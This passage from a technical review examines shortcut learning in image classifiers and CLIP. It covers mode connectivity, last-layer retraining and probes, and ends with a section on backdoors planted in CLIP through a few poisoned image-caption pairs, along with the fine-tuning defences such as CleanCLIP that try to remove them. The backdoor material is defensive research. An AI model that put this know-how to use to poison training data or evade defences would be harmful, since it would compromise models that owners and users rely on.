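Barriers also have causes that may be unrelated to shortcuts. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) found that networks without non-linearities stayed well connected up to eight layers when trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, while the Adam optimiser quickly broke the connection. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), small perturbations during fine-tuning led to barriers between otherwise identical runs, and earlier perturbations led to higher barriers. If such runs respond to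 cues in the same way, they are counterexamples to the conjecture, unless some symmetry accounts for the barrier.

### Fine-tuning on images without cues

Lubana and colleagues added cues to three sets of small images. In CIFAR-10, they drew a 3-by-3-pixel box whose position gave the class. In CIFAR-100, the colour of the box gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. For Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, with one type of clothing for each class. Only some of the training images had the cue, but when it was present it always agreed with the label.

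VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks were fine-tuned for 100 epochs on the original datasets, without cues. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the network before fine-tuning on images with cues, and the two responded similarly to altered images. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two, and the fine-tuned network became invariant to the cue.

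In a more practical experiment, ResNet-18 first trained on 47,500 images, 60% to 90% of which had the cue, and then on only 2,500 clean images. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for the 60% case. The last row shows a network trained from scratch on only the 2,500 clean images.

| Training on the clean images | No cue | Aligned cue | Random cue | Image replaced, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate (0.01) | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
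| Fine-tuning, small rate (0.001) | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| From scratch | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

After fine-tuning at the medium rate, the network classified 75.7% of images correctly without the box cue and 98.4% with the box in the right place. When the box moved to a random place, accuracy fell to 23.6%. This is close to a reversed-cue test, since a random box points to the wrong class about nine times in ten. When the researchers replaced the image but kept the box, the network still chose the box's class 83.4% of the time. A network that ignored the box would do so about 10% of the time.

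We can use these figures to estimate how often the network followed the box. Suppose that it follows the box on a share $q$ of images and otherwise judges the image with its usual accuracy of 75.7%. Then the random-cue and replaced-image tests give

$$
0.1q+0.757(1-q)=0.236,\qquad q+0.1(1-q)=0.834
$$

The solutions are 0.79 and 0.82, so the network followed the box about four times in five. The same calculation for the small rate gives 0.89 from both tests. The model is crude, but the close agreement between the tests suggests it describes these networks fairly well.

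The results table has no scores from before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning on clean images reduced the shortcut. Two other methods that train only on clean images, one of which retrains just the last layer, also left the model relying strongly on the box.

### The learning rate and its cost

With the 2,500 images, a large learning rate again made the network largely invariant to the cue, but accuracy on images without cues was often so poor that Lubana and colleagues left the results out. They describe such fine-tuning as essentially equivalent to training from scratch. Training from scratch gave 47.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 28 points lower than fine-tuning at the medium rate. A large rate is more practical with plenty of clean data, because the network can relearn what it loses, but anyone with that much clean data could instead train a new network without the shortcut.

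Their medium learning rate was 0.01, a tenth of the rate at which they usually started training from scratch. Palepu and Beam also cut their learning rate to a tenth for further training, and the shortcut survived in their supervised network, which fits this pattern.

Other research supports large learning rates for a different reason. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on data in which the cue agreed with the label in most examples but not in a few. Networks trained at higher rates relied less on the cue across several architectures, including a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on celebrity photographs.

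Their explanation depends on the images whose cue is wrong. Suppose a network's log-odds for the class indicated by the cue are 2. Its loss is then 0.127 on an image with the right cue and 2.127 on one with the wrong cue, about 17 times as high. If the network's scores triple, the ratio rises to about 2,400. High learning rates make the scores grow quickly, so the few images with wrong cues dominate the loss, and training moves the network away from the shortcut.

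Cue-free data contains no such images, so this cannot explain why a high learning rate worked on clean CIFAR-10. A more likely reason is that large steps overwrite weights that the cue and the image content share. Barsbey and colleagues therefore give a reason to use a high learning rate on data with some misleading cues, where errors push the model away from the shortcut, but not on data with no cues.

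### When the cue predicts the label perfectly

When every training image had the cue, fine-tuning changed the network even at a small learning rate, although a perfect cue should produce the strongest shortcut. A barrier appeared between the old and new weights, and the two networks responded differently to altered images. Lubana and colleagues explain that the original network had learned to ignore everything in the image except the cue. It had nothing useful to apply to images without the cue, so fine-tuning had to teach it the task.

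CIFAR-10 shows a milder form of the same effect. When the share of training images with the cue rose from 60% to 90%, accuracy after fine-tuning at the medium rate rose from 23.6% to 49.6% with a random cue and fell from 83.4% to 46.6% with the image replaced. The network therefore relied less on the box, although it had seen the box more often in training. At the 90% share, only 4,750 of the original training images lacked the box, so the network had probably learned less about the objects and made more errors for fine-tuning to correct. At the small rate, its reliance on the box stayed about the same. Dominoes showed no clear trend at either rate, so the effect is not general.

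However, a model can change its mechanism and still keep a shortcut. In the linear example from the previous section, training on clean images never changed the weight on the cue. A classifier that starts from $(0,3)$ has learned only the cue. Training it on clean images makes it sensitive to the core feature, which changes its set of invariances, but it responds to the cue exactly as before.

Most realistic shortcuts are imperfect, and a network that learns one usually also learns something about the task itself, as Palepu and Beam's supervised network did.

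### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Lubana and colleagues used the conjecture to design a remedy, *connectivity-based fine-tuning* (CBFT). If a barrier between two networks means that they use different mechanisms, then creating a barrier should force the network to change its mechanism. The method minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CBFT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{barrier}}+\tfrac{1}{K}\mathcal{L}_{\text{invariance}}
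$$

where $K$ is now the number of classes. The clean loss is the ordinary classification loss on the 2,500 images without cues. On its own, it gives standard fine-tuning.

The barrier loss uses the original training data, cues included:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{barrier}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big|1-\mathcal{L}\big(D_C;\,(1-t)\theta+t\theta_C\big)\Big|
$$

Here $D_C$ is the original data, $\theta_C$ the fixed weights with the shortcut, $\theta$ the weights in training, and $t$ a random position on the line between $\theta_C$ and $\theta$. The term pushes the loss at that position towards 1. Without such a target, training could raise the loss indefinitely.

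A barrier alone does not determine which mechanism replaces the old one. The invariance loss is meant to do this:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{invariance}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \bar h_k(D_C)-\bar h_k(D_{NC})\big\rVert^2
$$

where $D_{NC}$ is the clean data and $\bar h_k$ is the average feature vector just before the head for images of class $k$. The term pulls the averages for the two datasets together, so that a dog with a box looks to the head much like a dog without one. It doesn't require the same photograph with and without the cue.

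On CIFAR-10 with the cue in 60% of the training images, the method worked well. Accuracy was 74.1% without the cue, 71.5% with an aligned cue and 73.4% with a random one. When the image was replaced and the cue kept, accuracy was 8.75%, about chance. The method lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate.

The results on CIFAR-100 were weaker. With cues in 60% of the training images, accuracy was 42.7% without the cue, 65.0% with an aligned cue and 36.4% with a random one. When the image was replaced, the network gave the class indicated by the cue 14.6% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse, with 12.8% accuracy under a random cue and 85.3% of answers matching the cue when the image was replaced. When the new method was trained with cues in 90% of the images, 46.0% of its answers matched the cue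 after the image was replaced. This remaining dependence on the cue contradicts the paper's description of the features as "completely invariant" to cues. One possible reason for the weaker results is that 2,500 images provide only about 25 per class, which makes the class averages noisy.

Lubana and colleagues also removed each of the two added loss terms in turn. Without the barrier loss, the CIFAR-100 network scored 99.8% with an aligned cue and 17.5% with a random one, so it kept most of its shortcut. Without the invariance loss, the Dominoes network did badly whenever a cue was present. They suggest that it had learned to avoid the class the cue indicated.

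In the case with 80% cues, accuracy on Dominoes was 71.3% without the cue, 20.1% with an aligned cue and 22.2% with a random one. Any picture of clothing seems to have disrupted the network. If the network had merely avoided the class the cue indicated, it would have done much better with random cues, since nine in ten of them indicate the wrong class. Unfamiliarity may be part of the reason, because the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on clean images also fell, from 48.5% to 31%, when either kind of cue was added.

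It is also unclear how much of CBFT's success comes from the loss landscape. About 22% of the random positions on the line fall in the quarter nearest the network being trained, and these positions have the most influence because the gradient for $\theta$ has a factor of $1-t$. The barrier loss therefore raises the loss on images with cues at or near the current network, which would discourage it from using the cue regardless of the loss in the middle of the line. A version that raised the loss only at the current weights would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include one.

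The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is also unequal, because CBFT needs labelled examples that contain the cue and so cannot be used with clean images alone. Anyone who can add the cue to clean images could instead give every class the same mix of cues, which is simpler and penalises the shortcut directly. Lubana and colleagues did not compare CBFT with fine-tuning on such cue-balanced data.

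### Evidence from CLIP and other large models

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a direct test of the conjecture or of CBFT on a full-size CLIP model. The most closely related studies measure paths between models but don't test for shortcuts.

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, trained two versions of NanoCLIP, a small CLIP-style model, from different random starts and built a curved low-loss path between them. Earlier work had found such paths between classifiers, and this result extends the finding to contrastive training. It has little bearing on fine-tuning, where the two networks share a starting point and the question is whether loss stays low along the straight line between them.

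"Up to symmetries" is harder to apply to large transformers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) matches networks by continuous transformations of their weights, whereas Lubana's team only reordered units. A barrier between two CLIP models after reordering alone would therefore be weak evidence that they use different mechanisms.

*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) is the closest study to the case of interest. They fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights on one labelled image per class and measured the loss along the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. With plain SGD, they found no loss barrier on satellite images or pet photographs. Models fine-tuned on different images of the same classes were also linearly connected, even though they were about as far from each other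 as from the pretrained model.

Mrabah and colleagues' comparison of optimisers shows why learning rates from different studies are hard to compare. Adam's first step changed the weights 82 to 213 times as much as SGD's, depending on the dataset, and its accuracy collapsed. When they scaled Adam's learning rate so that the first steps matched, its mean accuracy over six datasets rose from 14.51% to 76.03%, slightly above SGD's 74.93%. What counts as a large learning rate for CLIP therefore depends on the optimiser, and the size of the change in the weights is a better guide.

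These results make it plausible that careful fine-tuning leaves CLIP linearly connected to its pretrained weights, as it did with the smaller classifiers. But Mrabah and colleagues measured the loss on the new task, whereas the experiments with boxes measured it on images with the cue. We therefore can't infer from a flat loss curve on satellite images how the model responds to a written word or a watermark.

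## Whether the shortcut sits in the classifier head or in the encoder

Someone who finds a shortcut in a classifier can retrain the whole network, or keep the encoder and train only a new head, which takes minutes. Replacing the head works if the encoder's vectors contain usable core features and the old head gave the cue too much weight. If the encoder has mixed the cue into the features that the task needs, a new head may also rely on the shortcut.

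### Representing a cue and using it

An encoder *represents* a cue if its vectors contain enough information to tell whether the cue is in the image. A linear probe trained to predict the cue tests this. A head *uses* the cue if its weights turn that information into a difference between class scores. A prediction *depends* on the cue if changing the cue in the image changes the output. Aligned-cue and reversed-cue tests measure this dependence.

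A classifier depends on a cue only if its encoder represents the cue and its head uses it, so finding the cue in the encoder proves only that a shortcut is possible. *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a 2026 workshop paper, is named for this distinction. The distinction also applies to zero-shot classification, where text vectors serve as the head. A watermark can change CLIP's choice between two classes only if it shifts the image vector at least partly along the difference between their text vectors.

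Auditing tools can also mistake a correlation in the test images for reliance by the network. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a check for this error, using skin images with an artificial microscope lens or timestamp. The networks learned to use the lens as a shortcut for melanoma, some more than others. The new method gave the lens a higher score in networks that relied on it more, and gave scores near zero to concepts that the network had not learned. Three existing methods barely distinguished a network with the shortcut from one without it.

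### A new head on an old encoder

A two-feature example shows how a new head can remove dependence on a shortcut while the encoder stays the same. Let $x_1$ be the core feature, 1 for patients with a disease and −1 for the others. Let $x_2$ be a mark on the image, 1 if it points to disease, −1 if it points to health and 0 if there is no mark. The encoder outputs $h_1=x_1$ and $h_2=3x_2$, and the old head adds them. A healthy patient with a disease mark scores $-1+3=2$ and is wrongly diagnosed with the disease.

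If we train a new head on cue-balanced images, with both weights starting at zero, every image that pushes the weight on $h_2$ up is matched by another that pushes it down equally. That weight stays at zero while the weight on $h_1$ grows. Predictions no longer depend on the mark, but anyone can still read the mark from the sign of $h_2$.

Suppose someone later trains another head on images whose marks always agree with the diagnosis. The encoder then outputs $(1,3)$ for disease and $(-1,-3)$ for health. The gradient for $h_2$ is always three times the gradient for $h_1$, so the weights grow in the ratio 1 to 3 and the score is proportional to $x_1+9x_2$. This shortcut is stronger than the original because the encoder still amplifies the mark. Park and colleagues describe their tests on frozen features as a measure of how easily a shortcut classifier can be placed on a fixed encoder. Their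 results varied greatly with the data used to fit the classifier.

On cue-free images $h_2$ is always zero, so training on them never changes its weight. A new head that starts from zero ignores the mark, while the old head keeps its shortcut. The reset causes this difference, so Palepu and Beam's decision to give only CLIP a new head complicates their comparison.

Resetting the head is not enough if the encoder mixes the features. Suppose the encoder outputs $h_1=x_1+3x_2$ and $h_2=x_2$, which contain the same information as before. On cue-free images, $x_2=0$, so the outputs are $x_1$ and 0. A new head trained on these images from zero learns to use only $h_1$, so its score is a multiple of $x_1+3x_2$, the original shortcut. When trained on cue-balanced images, the head makes errors until it learns to subtract $3h_2$ from $h_1$, which leaves only $x_1$.

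Cue-free data can therefore be enough to remove the shortcut with one encoder but not with another, even if a probe can decode the cue perfectly from both. Mixing would explain why shortcuts survived in Salman and colleagues' frozen encoders, and why Lubana and colleagues' network still depended on the coloured box after its last layer was retrained on clean images.

### Last-layer retraining

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) makes the strongest case for replacing only the head. Its method, deep feature reweighting, trains a network as usual, discards the head and fits a new one on a small set of examples in which the cue does not predict the label.

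The method requires knowing which examples have the cue. On Waterbirds, the four combinations of bird and background form four groups. Kirichenko and colleagues kept every example from the smallest group in the validation data and drew the same number at random from each of the others. They fitted a logistic regression to each of ten such subsets, with a penalty that pushes the weights on unneeded features to zero, and averaged the weights. Refitting on the original training data worked less well than refitting on these held-out examples.

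The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group, and mean accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training data. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and cue | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Mean, old head | Mean, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA hair colour, gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
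| MultiNLI, negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments, identity groups mentioned | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The last two are text datasets, one for judging whether one sentence follows from another and one for judging whether a comment is toxic. Mean accuracy fell because the cue helps on data that resemble the training set. Group DRO trains the whole network to reduce its worst group's loss and needs group labels for all the training data. It reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. A new head did better than Group DRO on two datasets and worse on the other two.

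Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem is how the head weights features, since ordinary training already produces good core features. They trained one network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey, so it could recognise birds well without the misleading background. In another test, the cue was a handwritten digit joined to a second picture. For some networks with a worst-group accuracy of 0%, a new classifier could still use the network's features to identify what the second picture showed. It did poorly only when the digit always matched the label and the second picture was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit.

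Later work that Kirichenko and colleagues cite supports their findings. Izmailov and others (2022) found that features from ordinary training were about as useful as those from specialised methods such as Group DRO. Qiu and others (2023) retrained the last layer without a balanced set by giving more weight to held-out examples with high loss.

Their results on texture suggest that the encoder matters too. ImageNet networks often classify a picture by its texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of such cases. Training a new head on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network from scratch on those images gave 81.4%. Much of the texture preference apparently lies in features that a new linear head could not correct.

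Kirichenko and colleagues also trained whole networks on different versions of Waterbirds. A network trained on birds against plain grey reached 75.2% worst-group accuracy on ordinary backgrounds, barely above the 73.8% for one trained with misleading backgrounds. Cue-balanced training gave 91.9%. Training on cue-free images therefore did not teach the network to ignore backgrounds. Grey backgrounds could not have taught it a link between water and waterbirds, so it may have struggled because ordinary backgrounds were unfamiliar.

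### Better accuracy with some dependence left

Worst-group accuracy can improve while predictions still depend on the cue. For example, a background can lower the probability of the correct class, "waterbird", from 95% to 60% without changing the network's answer. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) measured the distance between networks' class probabilities for images with the cue and for matched images without it. They divided this distance by the distance before any correction, so a lower score means the cue has less remaining influence.

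Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 89.8%, but the cue's remaining influence fell only from 0.89 to 0.61. On UrbanCars, where backgrounds and nearby objects are cues for the type of car, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 66.2% and the influence fell from 0.92 to 0.68. These results are averages over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. By the stated definition, an uncorrected network should score 1, not 0.89 or 0.92, so the measure needs a clearer explanation. If the scores are taken at face value, the new heads removed less than a third of the cues' influence.

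Wang and Lu also tested how far into the network one can undo a cue's effect at its original location. They ran the network on an image with the cue and on a matched image without it. At one layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the second run, then let the network finish. Their measure is

$$
W_l=\frac{z(x)-z_l}{z(x)-z(x')}
$$

where $z(x)$ is the original image's score for the class that the network predicts from it, $z(x')$ is the score for that class without the cue, and $z_l$ is the score after the replacement at layer $l$. A value of 1 means that the replacement undoes the cue's whole effect, and 0 means that it does nothing.

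For 86% to 93% of image-cue pairs, this measure fell to a low value and stayed there. This happened at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the network, depending on the dataset and architecture. By then the cue's effect had largely moved beyond its original location.

Some of this follows from the architecture. If a vision transformer's head reads only the summary token, replacing the patch tokens just before the head cannot change the prediction. We also can't tell from the spread across the image whether a new head would work. A ResNet's head reads features averaged over the whole image, so a new head's success depends on whether those features keep the cue separate from the content, not on where in the image they respond.

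### Seventeen probes on MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues trained different classifiers on the same frozen MedCLIP encoder, so their study is a good test of how much depends on the data used to train the head. They trained 17 linear probes to detect pneumothorax on 69,625 NIH images, with one probe after each of the encoder's 16 building blocks and one at the end. They also trained two sets of probes on 69,122 images from PadChest, a collection from a Spanish hospital, with one set detecting pneumothorax and the other an enlarged heart.

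Among NIH patients without pneumothorax, the last few probes made more confident predictions if the patient had a drain. Pedersen and colleagues measured confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, regardless of whether the prediction was right. We therefore can't tell whether drains made correct negative predictions more confident or led to false positives.

The clearest sign of a shortcut comes from comparing PadChest's two types of scanner, Imaging Dynamics and Philips. For an enlarged heart, the two supplied similar numbers of positive training images (3,034 and 3,190). The final probe's AUC was 0.917 on Imaging Dynamics images, 0.893 on Philips images and 0.905 overall. For pneumothorax, Philips scanners supplied 219 of the 248 positive training images. The AUC was 0.852 on Imaging Dynamics images and 0.801 on Philips images, but the overall AUC was higher than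 both, at 0.875, as it was for Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network.

A calculation that Pedersen and colleagues do not make shows how large the difference between scanners was. The pneumothorax test set had 78 positive images from Philips and 4 from Imaging Dynamics, with about 11,000 negative images from each. The overall AUC is an average over all pairs of a positive and a negative image, so

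$$
0.875=0.470(0.801)+0.025(0.852)+0.481a+0.024b
$$

where the first number in each term is the share of pairs of that kind. Here $a$ is the probability that a positive Philips image scores above a negative Imaging Dynamics image, and $b$ is the probability that a positive Imaging Dynamics image scores above a negative Philips one. Since $b$ must lie between 0 and 1, $a$ must lie between about 0.94 and 0.99.

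The same 78 positive images therefore outranked about 80% of the negative images from their own scanner and at least 94% of those from the other. The probe gave systematically lower scores to images from the scanner that had supplied few positive cases. It may have used the scanner's noise or the letter R on Imaging Dynamics images, but the patients sent to the two scanners may also have differed in health.

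The probe for an enlarged heart used the same encoder and showed no such excess. This fits the two-feature example, in which a head learns to use a cue when that cue predicts the label in the head's training data. But none of the 17 probes was trained to predict the scanner or the drain itself, so the study does not show where in MedCLIP either cue is represented.

### Camera traces

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that an encoder can contain a cue without much effect on predictions. It studied the barely visible marks that cameras, image compression and resizing leave in pixels. These marks can become cues because different subjects tend to be photographed with different equipment. In a large web collection, for example, pictures of football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

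Stojnić and colleagues separately measured whether an encoder represents an image's compression setting and how much that information interferes with object recognition. For the first, they trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the encoder's vector. For the second, they classified objects by their nearest neighbours among reference images in two tests. The image shared its compression setting only with references of its own class in one test, and only with references of other classes in the other. They measured interference as the difference in accuracy between the two tests.

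The table shows results for two remedies tested on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. One altered colours, removed colour or blurred images during training. The other added a linear layer to the finished encoder and trained that layer to hide the compression setting.

| Remedy | Compression recognised (%) | Objects recognised (%) | Interference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 78.2 | 2.7 |
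| Altered training images | 30.7 | 77.3 | 1.4 |
| Added linear layer | 31.2 | 77.2 | 0.8 |
| Both | 24.7 | 76.5 | 0.3 |

After both remedies, a probe could still identify the compression setting from the encoder with 24.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six settings. But nearly all of the cue's interference with object recognition had gone. The probe's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how weakly the cue now affected recognition.

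To test where the traces come from, the researchers gave each ImageNet class its own compression setting and varied how often images followed this rule. When more images followed it, the setting was easier to read and interference increased. Traces were already easy to read after two of the network's five blocks. They faded in the deeper blocks of an ordinary network but became even easier to read in those of a network trained with a strong link between class and compression.

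Stojnić and colleagues also trained encoders with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, in which camera settings were weakly, normally or strongly linked to the subject of the caption. Interference was highest with the strong link and tended to be lowest with the weak one. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the camera settings showed no such clear pattern, so for these encoders it was a poor guide to the settings' effect.

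A nearest-neighbour classifier has no trained head that could learn to ignore a cue, so the interference comes directly from distances between the encoder's vectors. A linear head on the same encoder might rely less on the traces, or more if the traces predicted the label in the head's training data.

### An attention head that looks at corner text

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) claim in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* that full fine-tuning leaves a shortcut in place. Despite the name, attention heads are unrelated to the classifier head. The researchers examined all 144 attention heads in a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and found one that often focused on the top left corner of chest X-rays, where hospitals stamp text.

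They compared the average attention to nine patches in that corner with the average for 36 patches in the centre. The corner received more than twice as much in 123 of 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. When they painted over the corner with realistic tissue, attention to the centre rose by an average of 52% in those 123 images and hardly changed in the other 77. This is good evidence that something in the corner attracts this attention head. They found similar heads in two other vision transformers.

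Muhumuza and Kalenzi then fine-tuned all the layers for 15 epochs. Of the 123 images that had met their threshold before, 121 (98.4%) still did. They suggest that fine-tuning may have strengthened the behaviour, but the number of images meeting the threshold rose only from 123 to 125, and the average ratio of corner to centre attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2.

Attention to a corner is not a shortcut in the sense used here. This attention head already attended to corners before the network was trained on any X-rays, so that attention cannot have come from learning that the text predicts a disease. The head may respond to any small, high-contrast region. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi covered the text with a plain grey square, attention to the corner increased.

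The test of whether predictions depend on this attention head found no specific effect. Switching it off in a separate X-ray classifier changed the prediction for 4.9% of the images with strong corner attention and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many other parts of the network also carry information about the text, so removing three heads makes no difference. The results are equally consistent with a classifier that ignores the text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also chose the two additional heads because their attention was narrowly focused, which does not show that these heads respond to text.

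What is missing is evidence like that of Hufe and colleagues, who linked attention heads in CLIP to errors by switching them off.

The fine-tuning experiment also provides little evidence about unlearning on clean images. The text stayed in the images, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that it still predicted the diagnosis, so nothing in training discouraged the classifier from using it. They used only 200 images, or 3,000 image presentations over 15 epochs, compared with 223,500 in Palepu and Beam's further training. Muhumuza and Kalenzi acknowledge the small sample and propose comparing fine-tuning with and without the text. A simpler test would be to give the fine-tuned classifier the X-rays they had already painted over and see whether its diagnoses change.

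## Triggers planted in CLIP and attempts to remove them by fine-tuning

A backdoor is a shortcut that someone plants on purpose. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch of noise, to a few training images and gives them captions that name a target, such as "banana". A CLIP model trained on data that includes these pairs works normally on ordinary images but labels almost any image containing the trigger as a banana. The model's owner may not know what the trigger looks like, so attempts to remove the backdoor usually start with further training on clean image-caption pairs, which don't contain the trigger.

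Planting a backdoor takes very little poisoned data. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) poisoned 75 of 3 million image-text pairs, and the trained model assigned 95.26% of test images with the trigger to the target class. This section uses "attack success rate" for that share, whereas Salman and colleagues, who put a yellow square on ImageNet photographs, counted any wrong answer as a success.

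### How a backdoor differs from an accidental shortcut

CLIP learns a trigger, like any other cue, because it helps match images with captions. An accidental cue usually competes with core features that also predict the caption. But if an attacker captions a street scene "a photo of a banana", only the trigger can help with the match. This probably explains how a model can learn a trigger from 75 pairs, which account for only 4,800 of the 192 million presentations over 64 epochs.

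One of Bansal and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. They put the trigger only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas, so the model could also use the content of the image to match it with its caption. The attack success rate was 83.58%, compared with over 99% for three attacks that replaced the captions.

A trigger in one training pair out of 40,000 is easy to miss, whereas Palepu and Beam's letters appeared on most of their training images. Accuracy on ordinary test images also stays normal, because those images don't contain the trigger.

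Because a planted trigger is rare, a model that stops responding to it should lose no accuracy on ordinary images, and any loss there comes from the cleaning method. An accidental cue does help on data that resemble the training set, so a model that stops using it often loses accuracy on such data, as Kirichenko and colleagues' retrained heads did.

Attackers can deliberately choose triggers that known defences miss, so a defence's good results on familiar triggers are weak evidence that it will work on a new one. The defender also doesn't know the trigger, so they cannot run a reversed-cue test to check whether cleaning removed it.

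### Plain fine-tuning and CleanCLIP

Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million image-caption pairs from the web. For their main comparison, they poisoned 1,500 of these pairs with one of four kinds of trigger. They then fine-tuned each model for 10 epochs on 100,000 clean pairs from the same collection.

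Plain fine-tuning used CLIP's ordinary loss. Bansal and colleagues' own method, CleanCLIP, adds a self-supervised loss within each modality, which needs no labels or matching captions. For images, this is the InfoNCE loss with a distorted or recoloured copy of each image in place of its caption. It pulls each image towards its own copy and away from copies of the other images. An equivalent loss does the same for captions and their reworded versions. Bansal and colleagues argue that learning about images and texts separately breaks the association between a trigger in the image and a target in the text.

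The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Trigger | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Within-modality losses only | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise | 99.94 | 99.8 | 0.9 | 10.46 |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 99.45 | 99.0 | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.17 | 98.0 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Patch on images with banana captions | 83.58 | 70.12 | 0.9 | 11.08 |

Plain fine-tuning left the first three backdoors almost intact, much as training without letters did in Palepu and Beam's supervised network. Fine-tuning with only the within-modality losses nearly eliminated all four, but zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell from about 19% to 11–13%. CleanCLIP kept accuracy above 18%.

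With 75 poisoned pairs, CleanCLIP reduced the attack success rate from 95.26% to 2.38% when Bansal and colleagues gave the within-modality losses eight times the weight. They also poisoned OpenAI's original CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. CleanCLIP then lowered the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

The amount of clean data needed to remove a trigger depended on the trigger. After fine-tuning on 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch of noise still worked on 53% of images, but the warping worked on only 0.16%.

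Supervised fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate more than CleanCLIP did. When Bansal and colleagues trained the image encoder to classify 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs, the rate fell to zero for three triggers and to 0.17% for the fourth. This may not contradict Salman and colleagues' finding that shortcuts survived full fine-tuning, because the learning rate was ten times CleanCLIP's usual one and the attack was tested differently. The attack had tied the trigger to the text vector for "banana", which a classifier trained on labels no longer uses. The encoder could still respond strongly to the trigger without the classifier answering "banana".

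Bansal and colleagues' measurements suggest that the encoder still responded to the trigger after supervised fine-tuning. They compared the vectors of 500 images with and without the faint noise. The average distances correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.80 in a model that was never poisoned and 0.19 in the poisoned one. The similarity rose to 0.72 after CleanCLIP and 0.65 after supervised fine-tuning. The trigger therefore moved the vectors more after supervised fine-tuning than after CleanCLIP, even though the attack no longer worked. Even with an attack success rate of zero, the classifier could still assign these images to some other wrong class.

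### Why the pretraining loss matters

CleanCLIP works much less well if the model was pretrained with the within-modality losses. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on 3 million or 6 million pairs, 0.05% of them poisoned with a patch of noise. Some models were trained with the image-text loss alone and others with the within-modality losses added, a combination that usually gives higher accuracy. After this pretraining, the attack success rate was above 99% for every model.

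They then ran CleanCLIP on 100,000 clean pairs for 20 epochs, trying many learning rates. The table shows the highest ImageNet accuracy among the resulting models with an attack success rate of at most 5%.

| Pretraining data | Pretraining loss | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs | Image-text | 16.00 | 16.49 |
| 3 million pairs | Image-text and within-modality | 17.04 | 14.16 |
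| 6 million pairs | Image-text | 23.76 | 24.04 |
| 6 million pairs | Image-text and within-modality | 23.86 | 13.05 |

Models pretrained with the image-text loss alone lost no accuracy, while the others lost 17% of their original accuracy with the smaller dataset and 45% with the larger one. Doubling the clean data, cleaning for up to 100 epochs or weighting the within-modality losses more heavily improved the trade-off somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

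More training could also make the model worse. In the runs that Verma and colleagues plot, models pretrained with the image-text loss alone all ended with high accuracy and a low attack success rate, so a defender could train for as long as their compute allowed. For models pretrained with the combined loss, the best checkpoint came partway through each run, and later epochs could lower accuracy and raise the attack success rate. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate and so can't tell when to stop.

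These results are for cleaning data with no poisoned pairs. When 5 of the 100,000 pairs were poisoned, cleaning could lower the attack success rate of models pretrained on the image-text loss only to about 30% to 50% without reducing their accuracy. For models pretrained with the combined loss on 3 million pairs, no run brought the attack success rate below 90%.
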